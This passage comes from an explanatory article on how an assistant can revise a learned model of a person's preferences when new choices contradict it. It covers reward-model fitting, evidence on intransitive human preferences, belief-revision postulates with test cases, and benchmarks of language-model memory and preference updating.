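The model does better with the eight original drink choices. It predicts tea over coffee 83% of the time, coffee over juice 57% and juice over tea 14%, which ranks the drinks tea, coffee, juice, as the Bayesian calculation did. But if the person chooses juice over tea a second time, the order becomes tea, juice, coffee, which the Bayesian calculation gave a probability of 0.6%. The model then predicts juice over coffee 63% of the time, even though the person chose coffee both times they faced that choice.

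Scores measure how far apart the drinks are as well as their order. The person has chosen tea over coffee all five times, so tea scores well above coffee. They have also chosen juice over tea twice and coffee over juice twice. No score for juice fits those choices well, and the best fit is halfway between tea and coffee. If the person chooses juice over tea a third time, juice gets the highest score, but the predicted chance that they will choose it over tea is only 52%.

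### How reward models handle contradictory data

More data doesn't necessarily fix this problem. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) gives an example with three answers, A, B and C, where A is the best and C the worst. People easily see that B is better than C, but A's advantages are hard to notice. They choose A over B 60% of the time, A over C 60% and B over C 88%. The majority is right about every pair, so there is no cycle, but the fitted scores still rank B first, no matter how many votes there are.

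Xing shows that scores can fit a person's choices if and only if the log odds of those choices, log(P/(1 − P)), add up to zero around every cycle of comparisons. If someone picks tea over coffee and coffee over juice, each 80% of the time, the odds are 4 to 1 for both. For scores to fit, the odds of tea over juice must then be 16 to 1, or a 94% chance. If the person also picks tea over juice only 80% of the time, no scores fit all three comparisons, even though their preferences are transitive.

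When the data break this rule, training still produces a set of scores. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove that these scores define the Bradley-Terry model closest to the true choice probabilities, weighting each pair by how often it appears in the data. The ranking can therefore depend on which pairs someone chose to compare.

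To see whether this matters in practice, Xing analysed votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two language models. Leaving out ties and pairs of models with fewer than 100 votes left 15,001 votes on 74 pairs. The part of the log odds that no scores could represent made up 4.2% of the total variation. Sampling noise alone would produce about 2.5%, and would exceed 3.5% only one time in twenty. So the misfit is probably real, but it is small, and it weakened when Xing counted ties as half a win for each side. It also isn't evidence that any voter has cyclic preferences, because transitive preferences can produce it, as the 80% example shows, and the votes mix many people and questions.

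Combining different people's preferences can also produce true cycles. If three people rank the drinks tea, coffee, juice; coffee, juice, tea; and juice, tea, coffee, their majority votes form a Condorcet cycle, just as the votes of the three criteria (recency, frequency and cost) did. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) uses a weaker test than Xing's, which a reward model passes if it gives the higher score to the answer the majority prefers. A reward model still fails this test exactly when the majority preferences contain a cycle. Under a standard model of how people rank answers, with three or more people, the probability of at least one cycle approaches 1 as the number of answers grows. This is a serious problem for a reward model that serves everyone, but a much smaller one for an assistant with a single customer.

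### What an average hides

Suppose a customer takes juice on ten hot days and tea on ten cool ones. Bradley-Terry gives the drinks equal scores and predicts an even chance every day. An observer that added temperature as a condition would have been right all twenty times. The Bayesian calculation also misses this pattern, because none of its six rankings depends on temperature.

*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a survey of preference learning, reports a proof that when one reward model learns from several types of people, pairwise choices aren't enough to identify those types. Researchers need rankings of three or more answers to tell them apart.

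A model that weighs all choices equally is also slow to register a real change of taste. If a customer has chosen tea over juice fifty times and then switches permanently to juice, the model will keep predicting tea until the customer has chosen juice fifty-one times. It assumes that the customer has one fixed preference. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, like Kanwal and Tran, criticise alignment research for making this assumption.

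An observer can adapt faster by giving older observations less weight. If a person chooses tea fifty times and then switches to juice, and the weight of each observation halves with every ten later choices, juice overtakes tea at the tenth juice choice instead of the fifty-first. But the observer then never has more than the equivalent of about fifteen full-weight observations, however long it watches, so it stays unsure even about tastes that never change.

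A *change-point* method keeps the old evidence at full weight and estimates when the person might have changed. Say the observer thinks there is a 1% chance that the customer's preference reversed just before any given choice. The observer compares two explanations of a run of juice choices: the preference reversed just before the run, or it never reversed and the choices are slips. The odds of a change start at 1 to 99, and at a 10% error rate each juice choice multiplies them by nine. They are 1 to 11 after one choice, still slightly against a change after two, and about 7 to 1 in favour after three.

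Fifty old choices of tea therefore barely delay the observer in recognizing a new preference. But the method needs a reasonable guess at how often tastes change. If the guess is too high, the observer will mistake a couple of slips for a new preference. The method also can't distinguish a change of taste from a temporary switch during a hot week, so the observer still needs the tests that separate the possible explanations for a contradicting action.

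### Refusing weak evidence

An observer can also keep a single definite ranking and decline to revise it. AGM doesn't allow this, because its *success* requirement is that the revised beliefs always include the new one. *Non-prioritised* belief revision drops that requirement. In David Makinson's *screened revision* (1997), the believer rejects anything that contradicts a core of protected beliefs. In *credibility-limited revision*, which Sven Ove Hansson and colleagues described in 2001, the believer accepts new information only if it belongs to a set of credible statements, and otherwise changes nothing.

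Neither method requires counting evidence, but the assistant can use its counts to decide what is credible. It compares the weight of the new preference with that of the lowest-weight set of old comparisons it would have to remove to accept it. In the drinks example, juice ≻ tea has a weight of 1 and the lowest-weight removal, coffee ≻ juice, has a weight of 2, so the assistant rejects the new preference. A second juice choice produces a tie, and the assistant accepts after the third. In the version with milk, the lowest-weight removal has a weight of 3, so the assistant accepts juice ≻ tea only after the fourth juice choice.

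In the drinks example, the Bayesian calculation ties and then reverses at these same points, because both methods look for the ranking that contradicts the fewest choices. The refusing observer has a simpler model because it ignores the second-best ranking.

A system that doesn't revise its model when a choice contradicts it must still record that choice. Otherwise it will weigh each new juice choice alone against two observations, and the customer could drink juice for a year without changing the model.

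The assistant can accept part of the new evidence and refuse the rest. For example, it might accept that the person wanted juice rather than tea that afternoon, but leave the general preference unchanged. Researchers in belief revision call this *selective revision*.

### Are people's preferences really intransitive?

All of these methods treat a cycle as a sign of error in the evidence. If people's preferences really are cyclic, the observer is correcting evidence that was accurate.

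Psychologists have argued about this since Amos Tversky reported intransitive choices in 1969. Intransitive preferences are hard to establish because people's choices are noisy. The usual sign of intransitivity is that someone chooses a over b at least half the time and b over c at least half the time, but a over c less than half the time. A person who switches between three transitive rankings, like those of the three voters above, can show this pattern without ever having a cyclic preference. *Transitivity of preferences* (2011) reexamined Tversky's data and more than 20 other studies of people and animals, and found still no unambiguous evidence of intransitive preferences.

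Later experiments repeated the same choices many times to try to separate errors from preferences. *Risky decision making* found very few truly intransitive people, if any, once the analysis allowed for errors. Birnbaum (2021), however, presented each choice 60 times over 30 sessions and found significant signs that 7 of 22 participants had intransitive preferences at least part of the time.

Birnbaum's choices came from a design meant to produce cycles, which Butler and Pogrebna (2018), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, had based on a mathematical paradox. Three lotteries with equally likely prizes illustrate it:

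- A pays 2, 4 or 9
- B pays 1, 6 or 8
- C pays 3, 5 or 7

If you draw a prize from each lottery, A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each with a chance of five in nine. Anyone who always picks the lottery more likely to pay more will therefore have cyclic preferences. Butler and Pogrebna report that with lotteries of this kind, a cycle can be the most common pattern of preferences.

Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani (2024), in *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences*, used response times to distinguish nontransitive preferences from random mistakes. People are slower and make more mistakes when a decision is close, so apparent cycles caused by mistakes should usually include at least one slow choice. In two existing sets of lottery choices, participants on average showed 20.6% and 15.4% of the possible cycles. Every choice was fast in 54% of these apparent cycles in the first set and 90% in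 the second.

The researchers also have a stricter test. A preference for x over y counts as revealed only if, for every time limit, the person chose x within that limit at least as often as y. One participant passed it all the way round a cycle:

| Preferred | Rejected | How often |
|---|---|---|
| 41% chance of $400 | 38% chance of $425 | 65% |
| 38% chance of $425 | 35% chance of $450 | 90% |
| 35% chance of $450 | 41% chance of $400 | 60% |

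This person twice gave up $25 for a slightly better chance of winning, then took the extra $50 when a single choice combined both steps. Another participant's choices looked just as cyclic, at 55%, 80% and 60%, but failed the test on the last pair, so noise could explain them. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues conclude that a substantial share of violations are genuine and that no transitive model with noise can account for them. Their conclusion holds only if stronger preferences lead to faster choices, which a lot of evidence supports, and if errors don't lean to one side on average.

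Cycles should be less common in ordinary life than these rates suggest, because lotteries that differ by $25 and three percentage points are close to ideal for producing them. In a study reported in *Transitivity Violations Undermine Rating Scales in Motivation Research*, 94 students compared their own motives. About 60% had no violations, and the average rate was 4%. *Within-alternative processing supports transitivity of preferences in multiattribute choice* (2026) also found some violations in three experiments, but people were much more consistent when the display helped them weigh up each option as a whole.

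Some people have cyclic preferences over some options, especially when they compare them feature by feature. One glass of juice is very weak evidence that this customer is one of them. The assistant would need to see all three preferences recur over the same period before taking the idea seriously.

### Models that keep the cycle

An observer that finds a stable cycle in a person's preferences can use a model that represents it. The General Preference Model gives each option a list of numbers instead of a single score. In the simplest version, each option has two numbers, which give it a direction on a circle, and the log odds of choosing one option over another are the sine of the angle between them. If the directions for tea, coffee and juice are 120 degrees apart, the model predicts that the person will choose tea over coffee, coffee over juice, and juice over tea, each about 70% of the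 time.

This version has trouble when one option beats everything. For water to beat all three drinks, their arrows would all have to lie within the same half of the circle, and arrows 120 degrees apart don't. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, prove that more dimensions help, but that for any fixed number of them some cycle leaves no room for an option that beats all its members. They therefore add an ordinary score:

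log odds of i over j = (r_i − r_j) + cyclic part

The cyclic part has a maximum size, so an option with a high enough score beats everything in the cycle.

Huang and colleagues tested this on RewardBench 2, where a reward model picks out good answers. With a small language model as the base, Bradley-Terry scored 55.9%, the best General Preference Model 56.4% and the combined model 57.6%. With a larger one, the scores were 70.1%, 70.1% and 71.0%. These gains are small and don't show that the models found cycles in anyone's preferences. The cyclic part can also pick up ordinary transitive information, as the researchers acknowledge, so it may have helped simply by making the model more flexible.

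### Extracting the consistent part

Nishimura (2012), in *The transitive core*, takes a different approach. He accepts the cyclic preferences as a description of what someone chooses, and looks for the part of them that can safely guide decisions on the person's behalf. He puts x above y in the transitive core if two things hold for every option z:

- if z ≽ x, then z ≽ y
- if y ≽ z, then x ≽ z

In other words, anything that matches or beats x must also match or beat y, and x must match or beat anything that y matches or beats. If the customer has the cycle tea ≻ coffee ≻ juice ≻ tea and ranks all three above water, the core keeps the three comparisons with water. It drops tea ≻ coffee because juice beats tea but not coffee, and it drops the other two comparisons in the cycle for similar reasons.

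The core can even keep a preference that lies on a cycle. Suppose the fourth drink is milk instead of water, and the customer prefers tea to milk, milk to juice and coffee to milk. The preference for coffee over milk is on the cycle coffee → milk → juice → tea → coffee. It stays in the core because coffee and milk both lose to tea and both beat juice, so no third drink gives a reason to doubt it. The core keeps none of the other comparisons.

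Nishimura proves that this is the only rule that meets six conditions. Roughly, the rule must:

- never add a preference the person didn't express
- keep every preference that is on no cycle
- ignore the names of the options
- treat a reversed set of preferences as the mirror image of the original
- keep an accepted preference when some options disappear
- accept a preference if no third option, taken alone, counts against it

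The core is also useful when people can't perceive small differences. Someone may prefer coffee with one sugar cube to coffee with five, but be indifferent between any two cups that differ by a single grain. If indifference were transitive, the person would have to be indifferent between one cube and five. Nishimura shows that the core recovers the true order of the cups, as long as the range of values is more than twice the smallest noticeable difference. This works because when two cups seem equal, some third cup is noticeably different from one but not the other.

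The core is poorly suited to an observer that learns from a few choices, because it needs a judgement on every pair of options and ignores how much evidence supports each one. In the drinks cycle, the three comparisons rest on five, two and one observations, and the core discards all three. This is even more cautious than the 2015 revision method, which keeps the newest comparison.

### Choosing from a cycle

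The standard objection to keeping a cycle is that the observer eventually has to act. *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom* (2025) points out that no utility function can represent intransitive choices, and repeats the money-pump argument against them. Nishimura gives a version of this argument for someone who acts on another person's behalf. If every swap to a preferred drink made the customer better off, the assistant could swap juice for coffee, coffee for tea, and tea for juice, and claim to have improved the customer's life three times, even though the customer ends up with the same drink as before.

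Zhi-Xuan and colleagues answer that rational agents don't need globally consistent preferences and can avoid exploitation in other ways. They seem to be right about a single choice. If only coffee and juice are available, the cycle doesn't matter and the assistant serves coffee. But the cycle is a problem when all three drinks are available, because whichever one the assistant picks, the customer would rather have another.

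*Nash learning from human feedback*, which *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* describes as a reaction to cyclic preferences, uses game theory. It treats the choice as a game between two players and looks for a strategy that no alternative beats more than half the time. In an evenly balanced cycle, that means serving each drink a third of the time. In an uneven cycle, the shares differ. If the customer picks tea over coffee 90% of the time, coffee over juice 70% and juice over tea 60%, the assistant should serve tea two times in seven, coffee once and juice four times. Juice has the narrowest win but gets the most servings because it beats tea, which has the widest.

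Few customers would want an assistant to do that. It could instead ask the customer, or use the ranking that contradicts the fewest choices and serve tea. If it serves tea, it could still keep the cycle in its records for days when only two of the drinks are available.

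## Checking that a revision was done correctly

A faulty revision can be hard to notice. Local retraction leaves juice ≻ tea in the drinks model, so an engineer who checks that pair gets the right answer. The cycle shows up only in other comparisons. To catch such errors, the engineer needs conditions that every revised model should meet and questions to test whether it meets them.

### Five conditions from belief revision

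Cadilhac and colleagues claim that their method meets five conditions they adapted from AGM. They say this follows from their definition of revision and give no separate proof. In the table, N is the old model, φ is the new preference, N ∗ φ is the revised model, and N + φ is N with φ added and nothing removed.

| Condition | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Success | φ ∈ N ∗ φ | The revised model contains the new preference |
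| Inclusion | N ∗ φ ⊆ N + φ | Whatever follows from the revised model would also follow if the observer had simply added φ |
| Vacuity | If ¬φ ∉ N and φ is consistent, then N ∗ φ = N + φ | If nothing conflicts with φ, the observer adds it and removes nothing |
| Consistency | N ∗ φ is consistent if φ is | The revised model contains no contradiction, unless φ contradicts itself |
| Extensionality | If φ and ψ are equivalent, then N ∗ φ = N ∗ ψ | The wording of the new preference makes no difference |

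In the drinks example, N contains tea ≻ coffee and coffee ≻ juice, and φ is juice ≻ tea. The 2015 method keeps only juice ≻ tea. The result satisfies success, and it also satisfies consistency because a single comparison between two drinks can't form a cycle.

It also meets inclusion, but inclusion rules out very little when there is a conflict. Simply adding juice ≻ tea would imply every comparison among the three drinks, so inclusion would also allow the assistant to enter juice ≻ coffee with no evidence for it. If the assistant draws only transitive conclusions, inclusion at least rules out invented comparisons between drinks outside the cycle.

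Vacuity fails on this example if we read the formula literally. The old model implies tea ≻ juice but doesn't store it, so ¬φ is not a member of N. The formula then requires the assistant to add juice ≻ tea and remove nothing, which violates consistency. AGM avoids this problem because its belief sets contain all their own consequences. For an observer that stores only direct comparisons, "¬φ ∉ N" has to mean that ¬φ doesn't follow from N. The 2015 procedure checks the transitive closure, so its definition is sound here even though the formula is not. If the new preference were juice ≻ water, it would conflict with nothing, and vacuity would require the assistant to keep both old comparisons.

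Extensionality requires that equivalent statements lead to the same revised model. Checking this is useful when preferences have conditions, because equivalence is then harder to see than it is between "juice is better than tea" and "tea is worse than juice". For example, someone who prefers juice to tea on hot days and also on all other days simply prefers juice to tea. A program should reach the same model whether it receives the two conditional statements or the single general one.

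AGM has a sixth condition, closure, which requires the revised set to contain everything that follows from it. Cadilhac (2013) lists it with the other five in *Preference Extraction and Reasoning in Negotiation Dialogues*. The 2015 paper omits closure because observers usually have incomplete information about preferences. That isn't a strong reason, since a closed set can be incomplete. For example, a model that contains only tea ≻ coffee is closed under transitivity but doesn't rank juice. A better reason to omit closure is that a closed set mixes derived comparisons with direct ones.

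None of the five conditions limits how many old preferences the observer discards. A program that responds to any conflict by erasing everything except the new preference meets all five. Local retraction, which preserves far more, meets four but violates consistency. (An observer that rejects weak evidence violates success, but by design.) An engineer therefore has to test separately that old preferences survive.

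### Conditions that amount to a ranking

Haret and Wallner propose four postulates for revising a chain of options. Two of them concern a single revision:

- **P1:** The result consists of the new preferences, some of the old direct comparisons, and whatever follows from these, with no cycle.
- **P2:** The result keeps every comparison that is not on a cycle with the new preferences.

Local retraction breaks P1 in the drinks example because its result contains a cycle. P1 also rules out the unsupported juice ≻ coffee that inclusion allowed. The assistant may conclude juice ≻ coffee if it has kept tea ≻ coffee, but it can't add juice ≻ coffee as a standalone preference.

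P2 should be read as protecting only direct comparisons, which avoids a conflict with P1. Under a broader reading, P2 can preserve an old conclusion after its support is gone, as happened in their worked example, and P1 forbids that.

The other two postulates concern new preferences o₁ and o₂ that are consistent with each other. They compare revising by both at once with revising by o₁ and then simply adding o₂:

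- **P3:** Everything in the joint revision also follows from the step-by-step result.
- **P4:** If the step-by-step result is consistent, everything in it is also in the joint revision.

For example, suppose the chain is tea ≻ coffee ≻ milk ≻ juice. The assistant learns juice ≻ tea, keeps tea ≻ coffee because it is the most important old comparison, and gives up the other two because they tie in importance. It then learns that the person still prefers milk to juice. The ranking becomes milk ≻ juice ≻ tea ≻ coffee, and the assistant should reach the same ranking if it learns both facts together.

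This requirement is too strong for some pairs of new preferences. Suppose the old comparisons in the same chain are ordered from most to least important. If the assistant learns juice ≻ tea, it keeps tea ≻ coffee and coffee ≻ milk and gives up milk ≻ juice. If it learns milk ≻ tea at the same time, it can't keep both tea ≻ coffee and coffee ≻ milk, so it gives up coffee ≻ milk, the less important of the two, and can then keep milk ≻ juice. It keeps the least important comparison only because the new evidence ruled out a combination of the others. Haret and Wallner therefore apply P3 and P4 only to *coordinated* preferences, where adding o₂ doesn't rule out combinations of old comparisons in this way.

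With that restriction, their representation theorem states that a procedure meets the four postulates exactly when it acts as if it used a ranking of the old direct comparisons.

The proof also shows how to find a program's ranking of two comparisons that have no option in common. To learn whether a program ranks tea ≻ coffee above milk ≻ juice, the engineer revises the chain by coffee ≻ milk and juice ≻ tea together. Keeping both old comparisons would complete a cycle, so the program has to drop at least one. If it drops only milk ≻ juice, it ranks tea ≻ coffee higher, and if it drops both, it ranks them equally. By the theorem, a program that ranks comparison A above B, B above C, and C above A must break one of the postulates.

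Breaking a postulate isn't always a fault, however. In the earlier example where the person chose juice over tea and water over coffee, the joint repair that lost the least evidence gave up only coffee ≻ juice and kept tea ≻ coffee. But revising by juice ≻ tea alone gives up tea ≻ coffee, and adding water ≻ coffee doesn't bring it back. A program that finds that joint repair therefore breaks P3. The postulates suit a program that should follow a fixed order of importance, but an engineer shouldn't impose P3 on one that adds up evidence.

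### A test that a builder can run

The conditions translate into five checks, which an engineer can run after revising a model by juice ≻ tea:

1. Ask for the new preference in at least two wordings. The program should answer juice each time.
2. Make the program recompute its conclusions, since a deleted one can return, then search for a path from tea to juice. There should be none.
3. Look for a cycle anywhere in the graph. Repeatedly remove an option that no remaining arrow points to. If this removes every option, the graph has no cycle. If it gets stuck, the remaining options contain one.
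4. Compare the direct comparisons before and after. Any that were not on a path from tea to juice should still be there.
5. Enter the same dated observations in several different orders. A program that recomputes its model from the full record should give the same result each time. If it gives old evidence less weight, changing the dates may change the model, but changing the order of entry should not.

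The fourth check doesn't measure whether the program removed more than it needed to along the paths themselves. If the program works on a closed set, the engineer can check this by comparing the number of removals with the minimum given by Alechina and colleagues' formula.

A small test case can exercise all of this. Give the program these records:

| Direct comparison | Observations |
|---|---|
| tea ≻ coffee | 5 |
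| coffee ≻ juice | 2 |
| tea ≻ milk | 1 |
| milk ≻ juice | 4 |
| juice ≻ water | 2 |
| soup ≻ salad | 3 |

The customer then says that they now prefer juice to tea, and the program treats the statement as certain. The right answers depend partly on the revision policy. The table gives them for a program that removes as little evidence as possible and for the 2015 method, which discards all the comparisons involved in a tie.

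| Which does the customer prefer? | Before | After, least evidence lost | After, 2015 method |
|---|---|---|---|
| juice or tea | tea | juice | juice |
| coffee or juice | coffee | juice | unknown |
| tea or milk | tea | milk | unknown |
| milk or coffee | unknown | milk | unknown |
| tea or water | tea | unknown | unknown |
| milk or water | milk | milk | unknown |
| juice or water | juice | juice | juice |
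| soup or salad | soup | soup | soup |

The question about tea and water is the easiest to overlook. Nobody ever saw the customer choose between them. The program ranked tea above water only because it ranked tea above juice and juice above water. Once the customer prefers juice to tea, that reasoning no longer holds, and a program that still ranks tea above water is keeping a conclusion it no longer has grounds for.

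Other wrong answers point to other faults. If the program has lost the customer's preference for soup over salad, it erased too much. If it repaired only the path through coffee, the third check will find the cycle tea → milk → juice → tea. If the program stores its observations, the engineer can also withdraw the customer's statement and repeat the questions. The answers should then match the "before" column.

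### Predicting trades in a board game

An engineer can also test a preference model by checking whether it predicts what people do. Cadilhac did this with online games of *The Settlers of Catan*, in which players collect resources and negotiate trades in a chat window. Cadilhac's program built a CP-net for each player from the conversation, updated it after each message, and worked out each player's best outcome. If two players' best outcomes described the same exchange, the program predicted that they would make it, and otherwise it predicted no trade.

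In one game, a player asks for clay and all three opponents refuse. The player then asks for ore, and an opponent offers it in return for wheat. The program marks the request for clay as inactive, adds the new preferences, and correctly predicts the exchange of ore for wheat.

The program had 61 possible predictions: 20 exchanges of one resource for another with each of three opponents, plus no trade. Cadilhac tested it on 254 dialogues, first with human labels for the offers, refusals and resources, then with labels from the program's own classifiers.

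| Method | Accuracy with human labels | Accuracy with automatic labels |
|---|---|---|
| Preference tracking | 91.8% | 73.4% |
| Best alternative, which merges successive offers | 87.5% | 68.4% |
| Always predicting no trade | 64.1% | 64.1% |

Preference tracking did better than the alternatives with both human and automatic labels, but its accuracy depended heavily on reading the messages correctly. It identified 75 of the 92 trades exactly, including the players and resources, when it used human labels, but only 34 when it used automatic ones.

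These results support tracking preferences, but they provide little evidence about the 2015 revision method. The program used the older correction rule, and its tables compared each option only with its opposite, such as being willing or unwilling to give ore, so the chains of three that make local retraction fail couldn't occur within a row.

### Conversations that imply a change

Recent tests use language-model assistants that must remember a user over many conversations. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) compares several earlier benchmarks. LongMemEval includes only explicit contradictions. PersonaMem-v2 tests whether models can infer preferences that users don't state directly, but not how they handle conflicts.

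The STALE benchmark itself contains 400 scenarios in which a later remark makes an earlier memory out of date without contradicting it outright. For example, a user says that they enjoy cycling to work every day, and months later mentions having broken a leg. The benchmark then tests the assistant in three ways:

- It asks directly whether the user still cycles to work.
- It makes a request that wrongly assumes they do, such as a maintenance plan for the bike.
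- It asks for a commuting plan without mentioning the bike or the injury.

The conversations run up to 150,000 tokens, the word fragments that language models process. Chao and colleagues tested several memory systems and models including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The best model answered 55.2% of the questions correctly. Models often found the new information but failed to use it.

The scores measure how well assistants track a user's circumstances, which isn't quite the same as revising preferences. Someone with a broken leg may still prefer cycling to taking the bus. A good preference model would keep that ranking and leave cycling out of the options until the leg heals. Some of the expected inferences are also debatable. In one example, a user who lives in Portland later finds a desert scorpion in their boot. The benchmark treats this as evidence that they no longer live there, but they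 could be on holiday.

*HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) tests preferences more directly. It contains six months of generated conversation for each of 360 simulated users. When a life event changes a user's preferences, the user mentions the event without stating the new preferences, though later conversations may express them. For example, one user likes philosophical questions and answers, but wants direct advice after becoming a chief executive. The model has to choose which of five replies suits the user now. When a preference has changed, one of the other replies usually fits the old preference.

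The best of 25 models, Claude Opus 4.5, answered 52.8% of the 4,245 questions correctly. Ten models scored below the 20% expected from random guessing. This is possible because Li and colleagues kept only questions that five models had answered wrongly without seeing the conversations.

Most of these errors can't be failures to update, since models also did badly on preferences that hadn't changed. Their accuracy was only 2.7 percentage points lower, on average, when the preference had changed. When they were wrong, they picked the outdated reply 29.2% of the time. They would have picked it 25% of the time if their errors had been spread evenly over the four wrong replies.

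A smaller experiment gives clearer evidence of a problem with updating. Li and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon only the relevant conversations for 200 questions, so the models did not have to search through months of text. They still scored 27.0% and 58.0%, no better than with the full history. Adding one sentence in which the user stated the change raised their scores by 22 and 11 points. The models could use a stated preference much better than they could infer one from an event. Asking them to take notes on changed preferences and answer from the notes lowered their scores to 21.5% and 42.0%.

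Some questions may not have one right answer. When three people read the conversation about the life event and the old preference, a majority chose the intended new preference for 86.7% of 60 sampled questions. That is well above the models' scores, but it suggests 100% isn't a realistic target.

An assistant also shouldn't revise a preference after every life event. To make the simulated changes realistic, Li and colleagues asked 160 people over 13 weeks to rate six related preferences before and after an event they had planned. Only 17.5% of the events were followed by a large change in two to five of those preferences, so an assistant that assumed such a change after every event would usually be wrong.

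*AlpsBench* (2026) uses real conversations to test whether models can extract, update, retrieve and use information about a person, and reports that models have trouble with preferences that change. *Towards Natural Personalization* (2026) finds that models follow preferences less reliably as conversations get longer and users express themselves less directly. It also finds that models struggle to apply a known preference in a new situation.

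### Do the consequences change too?

Updating one memory isn't enough if other memories depend on it. Searching for the affected memories by similar wording works badly when they have few words in common with the updated one. For example, a conversation about a new job may never mention the kind of advice the user wants. When Li and colleagues used a standard keyword search to retrieve the ten best-matching messages, it found the conversation about the relevant life event for only 18.5% of questions, compared with 22.1% for ten messages chosen at random.

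Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) in *PACMI* instead store the dependencies between memories. If a hotel sells out, their program marks the memory that the hotel has rooms as out of date. It then follows the links from that memory, flags for checking the claim that the hotel is a good choice, and keeps the decision to book it only as history. It keeps the old memories because the user may later ask what the plan used to be. The network of links resembles the assistant's graph of drinks, but its arrows mean that one memory supports another, not that one option ranks higher.

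The benchmark has 100 cases with three questions each. Every case contains one memory that becomes out of date, two that depend on it directly or indirectly, and three that should be kept. One of those three is worded similarly to the outdated memory, so the benchmark can detect programs that discard whatever looks related.

The program was the most accurate of the methods Wang and colleagues compared. When it didn't follow the links, it made 11 errors in its final answers instead of 3, but the difference was not statistically significant. Wang and colleagues also point out that they gave the program the correct links. The results therefore show that it can follow dependencies, but not that it can discover them in a conversation, which is likely harder.

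The benchmarks differ in the evidence they provide and in whether they test its consequences:

| Benchmark | Evidence of a change | Tests dependent memories or preferences? |
|---|---|---|
| LongMemEval | The user states it | No |
| PersonaMem-v2 | The user implies it, with no conflict to resolve | No |
| Chao and colleagues | The user mentions something that implies it | Yes, in some scenarios |
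| Li and colleagues | The user mentions a life event | Partly: linked preferences change together, but each question concerns one |
| Wang and colleagues | A new record replaces an old one | Yes, with the links supplied |

All five benchmarks provide the evidence as text, so none tests an assistant that learns by watching what people choose. Their dependencies also differ from those in the drinks example, so a model could do well on every benchmark in the table and still retain the conclusion that a customer prefers tea to water after the only reason for it is gone.

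### Are language models' own judgements transitive?

An assistant may use a language model to compare options on a person's behalf. If the model's judgements form cycles, they can put contradictions into the preference record even when the person has been consistent.

In *Aligning with Logic*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024) asked ten language models to compare items in pairs, then sampled groups of five items and calculated the share of groups without a cycle. Random answers would avoid a cycle in about 12% of groups, since only 120 of the 1,024 possible sets of answers match a ranking.

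When the models judged which of two summaries was more coherent, between 82.5% and 96.2% of the groups had no cycle. Asking the models to reason step by step lowered this percentage for all ten models, to between 42.6% and 82.3%. Liu and colleagues suggest that the reasoning may have led the models to use a different standard for each pair. These models date from 2023 and 2024, so their scores don't show how current models would perform, but the same measurement would work on any model.

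A model can score highly even if its judgements are poor. If each pair always appeared in the same order, a model that chose whichever item came first would never produce a cycle. Liu and colleagues therefore swapped the order of the two summaries. Without step-by-step reasoning, the models gave the same judgement both times for only 52.8% to 78.1% of pairs. An engineer who runs the drinks test on a language model should ask each question in both orders, and treat the preference as unknown if the answers disagree.
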